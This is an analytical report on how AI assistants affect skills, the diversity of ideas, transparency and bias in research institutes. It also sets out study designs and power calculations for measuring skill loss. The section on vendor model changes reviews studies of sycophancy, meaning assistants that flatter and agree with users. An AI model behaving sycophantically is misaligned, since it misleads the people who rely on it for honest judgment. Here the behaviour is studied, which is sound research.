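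Experiments on writing suggest that a shared model makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others rate them. According to Riva and colleagues, the stories with AI ideas were individually more creative but more similar. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays. Each extra human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each extra AI essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew.

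*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether rewards can undo this. In the study, 200 people wrote a short story and 400 wrote a product pitch, with or without an assistant. Half the participants could earn a bonus for originality and half for quality. The assistant's first drafts were very alike, and many stories opened with a variant of "I woke up". People edited these drafts heavily, but in 19 of 28 comparisons based on meaning and style, the finished texts were still significantly more alike than texts by people without AI.

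Among people who used the assistant to write pitches, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for quality, on six of seven measures. Those rewarded for originality also copied less of the assistant's wording, but their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote alone. The effect on stories was in the same direction but could be due to chance. Research organisations reward originality in principle, but much of their writing is project reports and administrative documents, where staff have little reason to be original.

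### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor's update can make earlier results hard to rerun, and it can also make a false trend appear in the data. Suppose the sociologist repeats her survey of farmers every year and has an assistant sort the answers. In the third year the vendor replaces the model, and the new version puts more of the ambiguous answers under "cost". The recorded share of farmers who name cost rises from 24% to 31%, and a ministry raises its seed subsidy, although farmers are giving the same reasons as before. A new human coder could cause a similar jump, but the sociologist would know that a new person had started.

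Model updates could also push assistants in one direction for years. Cheng and colleagues argue in a 2025 preprint that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it keeps people coming back. They add that developers train models on users' ratings, so users who reward agreement may make later models more agreeable.

In the best evidence so far, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Their participants also found an extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so vendors may gain nothing by making assistants more sycophantic. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The results may differ because people want more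 agreement about their personal lives than about an investment. The comparison of 102 models also covers only one kind of bias, and a model can change in many other ways.

### Narrower topics in the natural sciences

If scientists who use AI drift towards the same topics, this should show in what they publish. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

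Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a program that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the space that each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", because many scientists work on the same popular topic without engaging with each other's results.

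The main worry is cause and effect rather than chance, because both differences are averages over decades of research. The data are observational, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. AI papers clustered in data-rich topics, perhaps because AI draws scientists to them, or perhaps because scientists already working on them were the first to find AI useful. Productive scientists may also have been quicker to adopt AI, although the difference in output remained when the team compared people with similar early careers.

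The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed since AI arrived. Any group of papers with a method in common would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a mixed group. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so those papers could have added to the range of topics without displacing anything.

Most of the evidence also predates AI assistants. The methods Hao and colleagues found most often include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data and images and do not write or give advice. They see a similar pattern in papers from 2023 onwards but call this finding preliminary. If a scientist asks ChatGPT for a research question and doesn't mention it in the abstract, the team counts that scientist as not using AI.

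Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, blames the narrowing of science more on how researchers are rewarded than on the tools. Institutions judge researchers by their papers, citations and grants, so researchers choose safe projects that reliably produce papers, and AI helps them publish faster. If he is right, any tool that sped up publishing would narrow science, and changing the rewards would do more good than changing the tools. Jo and Raghavan's writing experiments fit his argument, since rewarding originality restored some of the lost variety.

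### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, offer a reason why scientists might not notice that their field is narrowing. They argue that AI appeals to scientists because it seems to overcome human limits such as too little time, too much to read and personal bias. This encourages scientists to trust it as they would a knowledgeable colleague. They then become open to three illusions:

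- They think they understand a phenomenon because an AI model predicts it accurately.
- They think they are exploring every hypothesis that could be tested, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

Because AI is efficient, the questions and methods that suit it can then crowd out the rest. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which yields more but is more vulnerable to disease. They fear a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

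They accept that some uses carry little risk, such as writing routine emails or code that the scientist could have written unaided. But they think competent users could still narrow a field by producing so much AI-assisted work that it crowds out other approaches. If so, an institute's range of research questions could shrink even if it protected everybody's skills.

Experiments support parts of the argument. Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which people who had searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge. The participants in the number game who grew more confident without finding the rule are another example. But the Middlebury students' fairly accurate guesses showed that not everyone who uses AI has such illusions.

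Messeri and Crockett raise a good objection themselves, which is that new methods have always tended to crowd out old ones. When psychologists began to run studies online, they relied more on questionnaires and less on observing behaviour. Messeri and Crockett reply that AI is more dangerous because scientists can use it at every stage of research and tend to trust it too much. That is plausible for an assistant that finds the literature, analyses the data and reviews the paper, but it remains a prediction.

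A narrower focus may also have advantages. Hao and colleagues note that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. A field with a hundred half-tested ideas might gain from more people working on the best ten, if some researchers keep looking for new ones.

People can also produce more while understanding less and be aware of it. Mathematicians said they understood few of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. Most sciences have no equivalent, so a scientist with a fluent AI explanation of an experiment may find it harder to notice what they don't understand.

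### How long the studies lasted

Hardly any of this evidence follows the same people for long enough to show bias building up.

| Route | Longest evidence | What happened over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt the tool's errors | One session in the experiments; one case study of clinicians | Errors persisted after the AI was gone; clinicians changed how they made decisions |
| The assistant agrees with its users | Three weeks (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Users felt more understood but no more certain |
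| Many people use the same model | One session in the writing experiments; 45 years of papers (Hao and colleagues), mostly from before AI assistants | Texts became more alike; AI papers covered a narrower range of topics |
| The vendor changes the model | A comparison of models from different dates (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No rise in sycophancy |

Comparisons between experienced and inexperienced users hint at what happens over longer periods. In the writing experiments, participants with more AI experience copied more of the assistant's text and wrote more alike. In the decision experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together after consulting the assistant than less frequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users have learned to discount the flattery and take in the information, which would benefit each of them. Both results also suggest that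 people who use assistants more end up more like one another. But the experienced users may have been readier to rely on AI from the start, and only repeated measurements of the same people could show whether they had changed.

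## Why early surveys miss slow effects, and which studies would catch them

Among the studies inside research organisations, the Fraunhofer survey came closest to tracking change over time, because Schmidt and colleagues asked Copilot users the same questions in late 2024 and again in spring 2025. They wanted to know whether staff accepted the tool, and they acknowledge most of the survey's limits. But many organisations evaluate their assistants in much the same way, and managers could easily take good ratings as a sign that there are no problems with skill, transparency, accountability or bias.

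### Six obstacles in one survey

Schmidt and colleagues took their main questions from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. The model explains whether people adopt a new system by how useful and easy to use they find it. Answers to the five statements about usefulness agreed so closely that Schmidt and colleagues suspect some are redundant, so the survey measured this opinion consistently. But ability can fall while the opinion improves, because a scientist who can no longer plan an analysis alone may find the assistant more useful than before.

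The timing was a second obstacle. The first round came about six months after staff got Copilot, and the second about four months after that, which is a short time for a skill to fade. Even a good test of ability in both rounds would have missed any loss that happened before the first.

Few people answered both times, so the rise in the average usefulness rating may reflect a change in who answered. Suppose two thirds of the 66 scientists in the first round liked Copilot and rated its usefulness at 1.1, while the other third disliked it and rated it at −0.9. The average would be 0.43. If only people who liked it answered in spring, the average would be 1.1, although nobody had changed their mind. The scientists' real averages were 0.42 and 1.09. This probably explains only part of the rise, because explaining all of it would require every disappointed user to have dropped out. Schmidt and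 colleagues had given participants pseudonymous IDs to match their answers across rounds, but the overlap was too small to use.

People who like a tool are also more likely to answer questions about it. About one in five of Fraunhofer's 550 licence holders answered in the first round and one in six in the second. The UK Department for Business and Trade collected better data on who replies when it tried out Copilot with 1,000 staff in late 2024. About 70% of them had volunteered for a licence, and the department picked the rest at random. According to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 82% of the usable diaries came from volunteers, so they were about twice as likely to reply as the others. Yet the volunteers were no more satisfied than the people picked at random, so the bias in satisfaction scores may be small. For skill, even the direction of the bias is unclear,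 because keen users may be the most skilled people in the organisation or the ones who have stopped practising.

Microsoft updated Copilot eight times during the survey, which may have raised the ratings. The updates could also have hidden a loss of skill, because users have fewer chances to miss a mistake when the assistant makes fewer of them. Testing people without the assistant avoids part of this problem, since they all take the same test whichever version they have been using.

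Finally, everyone in the survey had a Copilot licence. If their abilities had fallen, Schmidt and colleagues could not have told whether Copilot, a heavier workload or a change in staff was the cause. The more than 31,000 Fraunhofer employees without a licence in 2024 could have served as a comparison group, although some of them were probably using ChatGPT.

### How small an effect the survey could have found

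Suppose Schmidt and colleagues had included a test of ability in both rounds. Whether they would have noticed a decline depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study has a good chance of finding, usually 80%. For two separate groups of people, it is roughly:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and the result is a Cohen's d. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With 66 scientists in one round and 51 in the other, the square root of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ is 0.186, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.52. With 40 administrators in one round and 39 in the other, it is 0.63.

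A loss of 0.20 standard deviations would take a scientist from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. That is small, but the same loss every year would soon matter. The Fraunhofer survey would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Even if it had detected the loss, it would have overestimated it, because with so few people only differences of about 0.37 or more are statistically significant.

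The survey would have needed about 390 scientists in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.20. Measuring the same people twice requires far fewer participants, because stable differences between people cancel out. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two scores, which is plausible for a good test.

| True effect (d) | Different people each time: people per round | Same people both times: people in total |
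|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 19 |
| 0.30 | 174 | 52 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 118 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | 470 |

Waiting longer also makes a slow effect easier to detect, which helps an organisation that can't recruit more people. In the earlier model of fading skill, a professional who learns half as much from assisted tasks as from unaided ones falls from 1 to 0.94 in 4 months and to 0.79 in 24. If the standard deviation of skill among staff is 0.25 on that scale, the two losses are effect sizes (d) of 0.24 and 0.84. A comparison with people who had kept their skill would need about 270 people per group after 4 months, but only 22 after 24. These figures rest on invented values, but the required sample shrinks with time for any effect that builds up slowly.

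### When reported errors fall and missed errors rise

A larger and longer survey would still mislead if staff reported fewer errors because they had become worse at catching them. Suppose 10 of every 100 texts an assistant produces contain an error. At first, staff catch 8 of these errors and miss 2. A year later, they catch 4 and miss 6. They now report half as many errors but miss three times as many, so if a survey asks about trouble with the assistant, they will honestly answer that there is less of it.

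| Per 100 texts | Errors made | Errors caught and reported | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Second year, staff check less well | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Second year, the assistant has improved | 5 | 4 | 1 |

An organisation that counts only reported errors cannot tell the second row from the third. The British ministry had this problem when it asked Copilot users whether they had seen Copilot present false information as fact. About 22% said yes and 43% said no, while others were unsure or did not answer. The ministry says it is unclear whether users could not identify false information, could not remember it or did not want to answer.

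A colleague could plant 20 known errors in material that staff are about to check. The share that staff find would measure how well they check, however good the assistant is. Staff would have to agree to this in advance, and somebody would have to remove any planted errors they missed.

Researchers can also estimate how many errors were missed without planting any. Suppose two people separately check the same 500 texts. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 50, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second checker found half of the errors on the first checker's list, so she probably finds about half of all errors. Since she found 50, the total is probably about 100. Together they found 70, so about 30 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated catches in the same way. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everybody to see, or if both checkers rely on the same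 assistant.

### What people believe and what researchers measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared people's beliefs about their speed with measurements. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

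The trial was small. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, puts the probability of an average slowdown at only 66% to 79%. It also calculates that repeat trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, if results varied as much as they do between trials in medicine and economics. But even if AI had no effect on speed, the programmers' estimate of 20% was far too high.

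AI has improved a lot since early 2025, and METR's second trial, which began that August, suggests a gain. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), while the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The team believes the true gain is larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. Beliefs about speed may therefore be closer to the truth now, but this trial cannot show how close.

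METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 129 of them academics and doctoral students. The median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They seem to have become more cautious, and may have corrected for the earlier result or overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

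The British ministry checked its users' reports by watching people work. In their diaries, users estimated that Copilot saved them two hours on each data analysis. The ministry reduced this to 0.6 hours to account for unused output and unnecessary tasks. It then gave a short analysis task in Excel to people with and without Copilot, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users took 25 minutes and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others took about 20.5 minutes and scored 2.7.

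On summaries of reports, by contrast, the diaries were right that Copilot saved time. Copilot users finished in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 minutes for those without it, and were more accurate. Only two or three people did each task in each group, so one unusually good or bad analyst could have determined the result. The ministry concluded that bias had little effect on its overall time figures. But an average over many tasks can be roughly right even when users misjudge one kind of work, such as data analysis, which matters most to a research organisation.

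People may judge their own learning more accurately than their speed. The Middlebury students and the programmers who learned Trio had a fair idea of how AI had affected them, but they were judging one session that had just ended. Staff who estimate how three years of AI use has affected them have no clear memory of their earlier ability, and the colleagues they could compare themselves with may have changed in the same way.

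*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited survey, relies on self-reports. It collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used it at least weekly. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. For most kinds of thinking, most respondents said that AI had reduced the effort.

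People can put in less effort without losing ability, since saving effort is the reason for using the tool. Confidence in the AI may also be highest on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking anyway. Someone who checks badly may still report having checked. The survey is good evidence of how people think they work with AI, but it did not test whether they could still do the work without it.

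Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, apparently because they left more of their thinking to the tools. Younger participants used the tools more and scored lower. Gerlich questioned each person only once, so the survey can't show which came first. AI use may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may also use AI more.

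### Fair comparisons over time

A baseline test, given before people get the tool, is not enough without a comparison group, because people get better at any test they repeat. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the 75 people who never asked for help placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute in the first round and 3.86 in the last. People who could buy cheap help improved by 1.32 objects per minute, but the control group improved by 1.95, so the help may have slowed their learning. That difference is uncertain, as chance alone would produce one that large in that direction about one time in ten. Without the control group, the improvement of 1.32 could have been mistaken for evidence that the help had taught people something.

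A lottery for start dates would provide a comparison group without denying anyone the tool. Half the staff would get the assistant now and the rest a year later, so the second group would serve as the control during that year. Without a lottery, researchers can compare groups that started at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this with work records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. However, the firms chose their own dates, and those that adopted early may have been changing in other ways too.

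Comparison groups are getting harder to keep because people can use AI on their own accounts. If 30% of the control group use it as much as the treatment group, a true effect of 0.20 shrinks to a measured 0.14, and the study needs 800 people per group instead of 390. METR's latest design, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has no group without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same program and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This design works well for measuring what a newer model adds, but it cannot show what people can do without AI.

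A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, which Fraunhofer's survey could not do. But a panel study's average rises if the people who find the tests hardest drop out, for the same reason that it may have risen at Fraunhofer. In a good panel study, researchers therefore try to test the people who leave, and compare their earlier scores with those of the people who stay.

### Testing people without the assistant

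What a withdrawal test measures depends on when it is given. A test minutes after the AI is removed also measures the effects of surprise and lack of warm-up, as in the experiment with fractions. A test on an ordinary working day shows what staff would do if the assistant failed that morning. If the same people take another test after several weeks without the assistant, the difference between the two scores shows how much of any loss was habit. The two colonoscopy studies did not answer this question.

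METR suggests taking AI access away from randomly chosen people for a month to find out what it is worth to them. The median respondent in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for that month, so staff are unlikely to accept losing it for long. An organisation would have to limit such trials to small groups and short periods. People who use the assistant because of a disability should be exempt, since their results would measure the loss of an aid.

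An outage takes an assistant away without anyone having to organise it. An institute could learn from one, as researchers did with the customer-support agents, if it recorded when its assistant was down and compared work from those days with work from ordinary days. Outages are short, though, and staff at a research institute may wait or switch to another assistant. Users lose access for longer when a licence ends. The British ministry's licences ran out at the end of December 2024, and some users, especially those with disabilities, said they found it hard to readjust. The ministry had not tested anybody before the pilot, so it could not measure how losing Copilot affected their work.

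### Measuring transparency, accountability and bias

For transparency, an institute can compare what its logs record with what staff declare. If the logs show that teams used the assistant for 60 of last year's 80 reports, and 12 of those 60 mention it, then one in five declared its use. An automatic classifier, which Liao and colleagues used, can analyse the logs without anyone reading the chats. The logs miss anything staff do on private accounts, so the true share declared may be lower.

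Memory alone can produce some mismatch. Wu and colleagues excluded 8 of their 150 recruits because their accounts of using AI did not match the log, even though they were describing puzzles they had solved within the past hour. A scientist who fills in a declaration months after the analysis will probably remember less.

Accountability is harder to count, but a drill can test one part of it. Each year an examiner picks 30 finished reports at random, chooses one important figure in each, and asks the person who signed the report to explain how it was produced. The examiner notes whether the explanation is right and how long it took. The heat pump report would have failed this drill. If 24 of the 30 can explain their figure, the true share for the whole institute probably lies between about 63% and 90%. That is imprecise, but enough to notice if the share later falls to half.

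Detecting bias requires comparing the same work done with and without the assistant. An institute could have 40 old grant proposals assessed both ways and ask a panel that doesn't know which assessments were assisted to compare the reasons given. It could also measure whether assisted assessors favour certain topics or styles, and whether their scores are more alike than those of unassisted assessors. Old proposals are useful because the institute knows which funded projects succeeded, although it doesn't know how the rejected ones would have done.

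To detect a change in the model, the institute needs a fixed set of material that people have already judged. The sociologist could keep 300 farmers' answers that two colleagues sorted by hand and run them through the assistant after every update. If the share sorted under "cost" jumps, the model has changed, because the answers are the same. The set works as a test only if none of it is ever used as an example in a prompt. Each check takes an afternoon.

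### What an experiment with 7,137 workers could see

Microsoft has already run a large randomised experiment with an office assistant, so such a study is feasible. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Because each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences at the time, a random draw decided which half of the participants got one. Microsoft's software recorded everyone's activity for at least four months before the experiment started and for up to 24 weeks after it started. If workers were independent of one another, a simple comparison of groups this large could detect an effect of about d = 0.07. The smallest detectable effect was somewhat larger, because colleagues at the same firm resemble each other.

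Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who were given a Copilot licence spent 1.3 hours less. Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours. This estimate assumes that the licence had no effect on people who used Copilot less often. If they also saved time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. Time in meetings and the number of documents people completed did not change.

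The experiment avoided several of the Fraunhofer study's problems because it had a baseline, a randomised control group, the same people throughout and records that didn't depend on who answered a survey. Updates to Copilot could have contributed to the difference in email time only as part of the effect of having Copilot. However, some people in the control group got licences anyway, five firms ended the experiment early, and everyone was free to use ChatGPT.

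To protect privacy, Dillon and colleagues did not see what anyone wrote. Regular users opened about 21 fewer emails a week, out of roughly 158, but the researchers cannot tell whether Copilot's summaries had made those emails unnecessary or whether people had missed something important. They did not measure anyone's ability without Copilot, and 24 weeks would have been a short time to detect a change in skill. A firm that likes the tool will want to give it to everybody, which leaves no group without it for comparison. Most of the participants worked in business, in jobs such as analyst or project manager.

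Microsoft's experiment could have measured unassisted competence as well as time if a few hundred of its 7,137 workers had done an hour of work without AI before random assignment and again at the end. This would have been a small addition to what Microsoft organised.

### A three-year study that one institute could afford

An institute with 600 staff could run a smaller version. Most of its staff probably use a chat assistant already, so it is too late for a baseline without any AI. But if the institute is about to introduce an agent that can carry out whole analyses and draft whole reports, it could ask for 240 volunteers and randomly assign half to get the agent in month 3 and half in month 15.

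| Month | What happens | What the institute learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | All 240 take a half-day test without AI | Everyone's starting level |
| 3 | The first group gets the agent | |
| 15 | All take the test again, then the second group gets the agent | The effect of one year with the agent |
| 27 | All take the test again | Whether the second group follows the same path as the first, and whether two years differ from one |
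| 36 | All take the test again, a random half of each group after two weeks without the agent | Whether any loss is habit or skill |

The test has three parts. People look for planted errors in an analysis or a text, do a short task from their own job, and explain a figure from one of their recent reports. For the job task, scientists might repair a faulty script, and administrators might apply a contract rule to an unusual case. The institute writes four versions of the test and shuffles them among people and rounds, so that higher scores on an easy version aren't mistaken for improvement. Two markers score each test without knowing who took it or when.

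The results should go to an outside team and never to line managers, because people who fear for their jobs will either avoid a test or practise for it. The team should also write down in advance which comparisons it will make, because with four rounds and three parts, anyone who looks long enough will find a difference by chance.

With 100 people remaining in each group at month 15, the study can detect a d of about 0.28, provided baseline and month-15 scores correlate at 0.7. Without the baseline, it could detect only effects of 0.40 or more. If 30% of the second group use a similar agent on private accounts, the true effect would again have to be 0.40 to be detected. Two institutes following the same plan could together detect 0.20. A result of zero would rule out a large loss within a year, because the interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.20. Comparing two years of use with one is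 less sensitive, because both groups have the agent by then.

Measuring the other three effects takes little extra work. Each year the outside team compares logs with declarations, runs the drill on 30 reports and has a panel compare assisted and unassisted assessments. Someone also reruns the fixed set of material after each update. These measures cover the whole institute and have no control group, so a change in them is a reason to look closer but does not prove that the agent caused it.

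The 240 people will spend 3,840 hours taking four tests of four hours each. Marking takes another 960 hours if each marker spends half an hour per test, and a coordinator working half-time for three years adds a year and a half of work. The total is about four and a half years of one person's time, or 0.25% of what the 600 staff work in three years. The yearly checks add a few weeks.

The study would remain weak on doctoral students. If 20 start each year and a lottery decides who gets the agent at once and who waits, the institute has 30 in each group after three years, and the smallest effect it could detect is a d of about 0.72. Never-skilling could do serious harm at effects well below that. Universities could solve this by pooling their new students under one lottery, since 400 students would lower the smallest detectable d to 0.28. They would have to set up the lottery before the students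 start, while some new students have still learned to program or write without an assistant.

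## Which skills to protect, and what has been shown to help

Testing staff for three years would waste money if nobody needed the skills any more, and an institute could reasonably decide that this is true of some skills. If an assistant analyses data better than the statistician who uses it, she could do new research in the time she would need to stay in practice.

Scientists have given up skills before. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers work out by hand what their statistics software computes. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, raise this as an objection to their own case for human-led science. They assume throughout that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research, so their argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes.

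One argument is that earlier losses of skill differed from those AI may cause in two ways. When most physicists stopped deriving a result, a toolmaker or teacher usually still understood it and could answer questions about it. Earlier tools also took over single steps and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would expose its errors. The second difference is more serious, because losing human experts matters less if an assistant can explain the method, although people still have to ask.

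### Reasons to keep a skill that AI performs better

The usual reason for protecting a skill is that somebody has to check the assistant's work. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, by Ai2, an American institute that builds open AI models, reports on interviews with 17 scientists. Ai2 gives the example of a researcher who has AI review the literature and must make sure it did not overlook conflicting evidence.

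Better AI has weakened this reason. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI. Most of those AI systems did not generate text, but the problem could easily carry over to assistants. Someone who often overrules an assistant that is usually right will replace some right answers with wrong ones.

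People still have to know what the work was supposed to show. In the heat pump report, the assistant calculated the average correctly, but for 300 homes instead of 400. A second assistant would probably have found the missing 100 if asked to count the homes. The habit of asking what a figure covers would have prevented the error, and a person can have this skill without being quick at calculating averages.

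Skills also protect an institute if the tool fails, or if the vendor raises the price or withdraws the model. But an institute can switch to another vendor or keep a copy of an open-weight model, so this reason applies only to skills that people would need immediately and could not relearn in time. Riva and colleagues hypothesise that teams will lose more performance during outages if shared AI tools have replaced the practice or the written records of what the team knows. An institute could test this by comparing teams the next time its assistant goes down.

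Senior scientists also need their skills to train successors. An assistant can do some of this teaching, as the Middlebury students found, so an institute that loses its last expert in a method can still relearn it. This reason for protecting a skill also depends on the others, because training successors is only useful if the skill will still be used.

The last reason holds however good AI becomes. Heidari and Mohseni argue that one purpose of science is for people to understand the world, and that an archive of correct findings nobody can explain does not achieve it. A scientific community understands a claim, in their sense, when it can explain and challenge the claim and keep the necessary skills without depending on one AI system. They would label results such as OpenAI's computer-checked proofs "verified" at first, and "understood" only once people can explain them. Stevance (2026),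 in *Computers can help us to do science*, makes the same point about the purpose of science from astrophysics.

An obvious objection is that people could die while scientists insist on understanding a cure that AI has already found. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use the cure at once while researchers try to explain it, just as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. In exceptional emergencies, they would even let AI do the research without anyone trying to understand it at the time, provided that the people affected decide this democratically and scientists disclose it. They admit that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

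Experiments cannot settle whether understanding is worth that sacrifice, because it is a question of values. Someone who thinks science exists to produce cures and technology will want to keep far fewer skills than Heidari and Mohseni do. Even on their view, it is the scientific community as a whole that has to understand, so each scientist can let many skills go as long as enough colleagues keep them. The argument also has little bearing on the work of the finance office.

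### An argument among astronomers

Astronomers have argued about this more openly than most scientists. Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, wants scientists to limit their use of AI. He thinks handing deep engagement with scientific questions to AI will make scientists less sharp, and that students who learn by prompting a chatbot will never gain the expertise they need to supervise it. Universities might then replace doctoral fellowships with cheaper access to AI agents.

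Trotta's claim that entirely novel problems were still beyond AI agents is out of date, because OpenAI has since released proofs for problems that experts had worked on for years. His concern about AI's effect on people doesn't depend on AI being weak, but his evidence for it comes from experiments on essay writing and creative thinking. He says only that it "seems plausible" that the results carry over to scientific reasoning.

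In *Large language models are not the problem*, Peiris (2026) blames the way institutions reward science. Peiris argues that scientists were already publishing thin, poorly checked papers because committees counted papers, and that supervisors with large grants were using students to carry out projects instead of teaching them to think. AI makes this old problem more visible and perhaps worse. Peiris, who uses Claude to test arguments, adds that if a machine can replicate a scientist's contribution, the work was not scientific enough to begin with.

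That last claim is hard to defend now, because the mathematicians whose problems OpenAI's model solved had not been doing thin work. Peiris's point about rewards is stronger, but a student who spent years on routine analysis at least learned to do it. If the supervisor still wants only papers and an agent now runs the analysis, the student may learn neither to do the analysis nor to think. Peiris accepts that some skills come only from doing the work, and shares the concern about systems that run whole projects with hardly any human oversight.

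Hogg (2026), a postdoctoral researcher on a fixed-term contract, wrote *Agentic research is oxymoronic* after eight months of using AI agents almost daily. Hogg would delegate computation, because people can verify the result, but not interpretation, which has no correct answer to check it against. Hogg argues that anyone who can judge an AI's interpretation should produce their own, and that anyone who can't judge it cannot honestly sign it. The second claim is strong, but the first is weaker because supervisors routinely judge their students' interpretations without having written them.

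These three authors would protect much the same skills: choosing a question, judging whether a method fits it, and working out what the result means. They disagree mainly about whether to limit the use of AI assistants or change how researchers are rewarded, and an institute can do some of both.

### A test for sorting skills

An institute can sort its skills by asking three questions about each.

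1. Without this skill, would people still notice a wrong result before it did harm?
2. If the assistant disappeared for a month, could people pick the skill up again in time?
3. Can people learn the other skills they need without ever having done this task themselves?

If the answer to the first or second question is no, enough people should keep practising the skill. If only the third answer is no, the institute should teach the skill once and then let people use the assistant. If all three answers are yes, it can let the skill lapse. The second question follows Riva and colleagues, who would choose which skills to preserve by their strategic importance and by how much harm their loss would cause when the system fails. The table applies the test to a few examples, and the answers would differ between institutes.

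| Skill | Errors noticed without it? | Recovered in time? | Other skills possible without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an analysis answers the question | No | No | No | Keep |
| Applying a contract rule to an unusual case | No | No | Yes | Keep |
| Reading a paper closely enough to criticise it | No | Yes | No | Keep |
| Writing and debugging an analysis script | Yes, if someone tests it | Yes | No | Teach once |
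| Working out a standard statistical test by hand | Yes, other software gives the answer | Yes | No | Teach once |
| Remembering a programming language's commands | Yes, the script fails | Yes | Yes | Let go |
| Formatting a bibliography | Yes | Yes | Yes | Let go |

Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, makes a similar distinction for scientists who use AI models. They no longer need to know how to program a deep-learning model from scratch, but they do need to understand how people design and test one, and to challenge its output.

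Which tasks researchers can delegate to AI can depend on the field. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI search for and screen papers in a systematic review, because reviewers gain their understanding when they combine the findings. In ethnography, a researcher lives or works with the people studied, and that relationship is the method, so delegating it would change the research.

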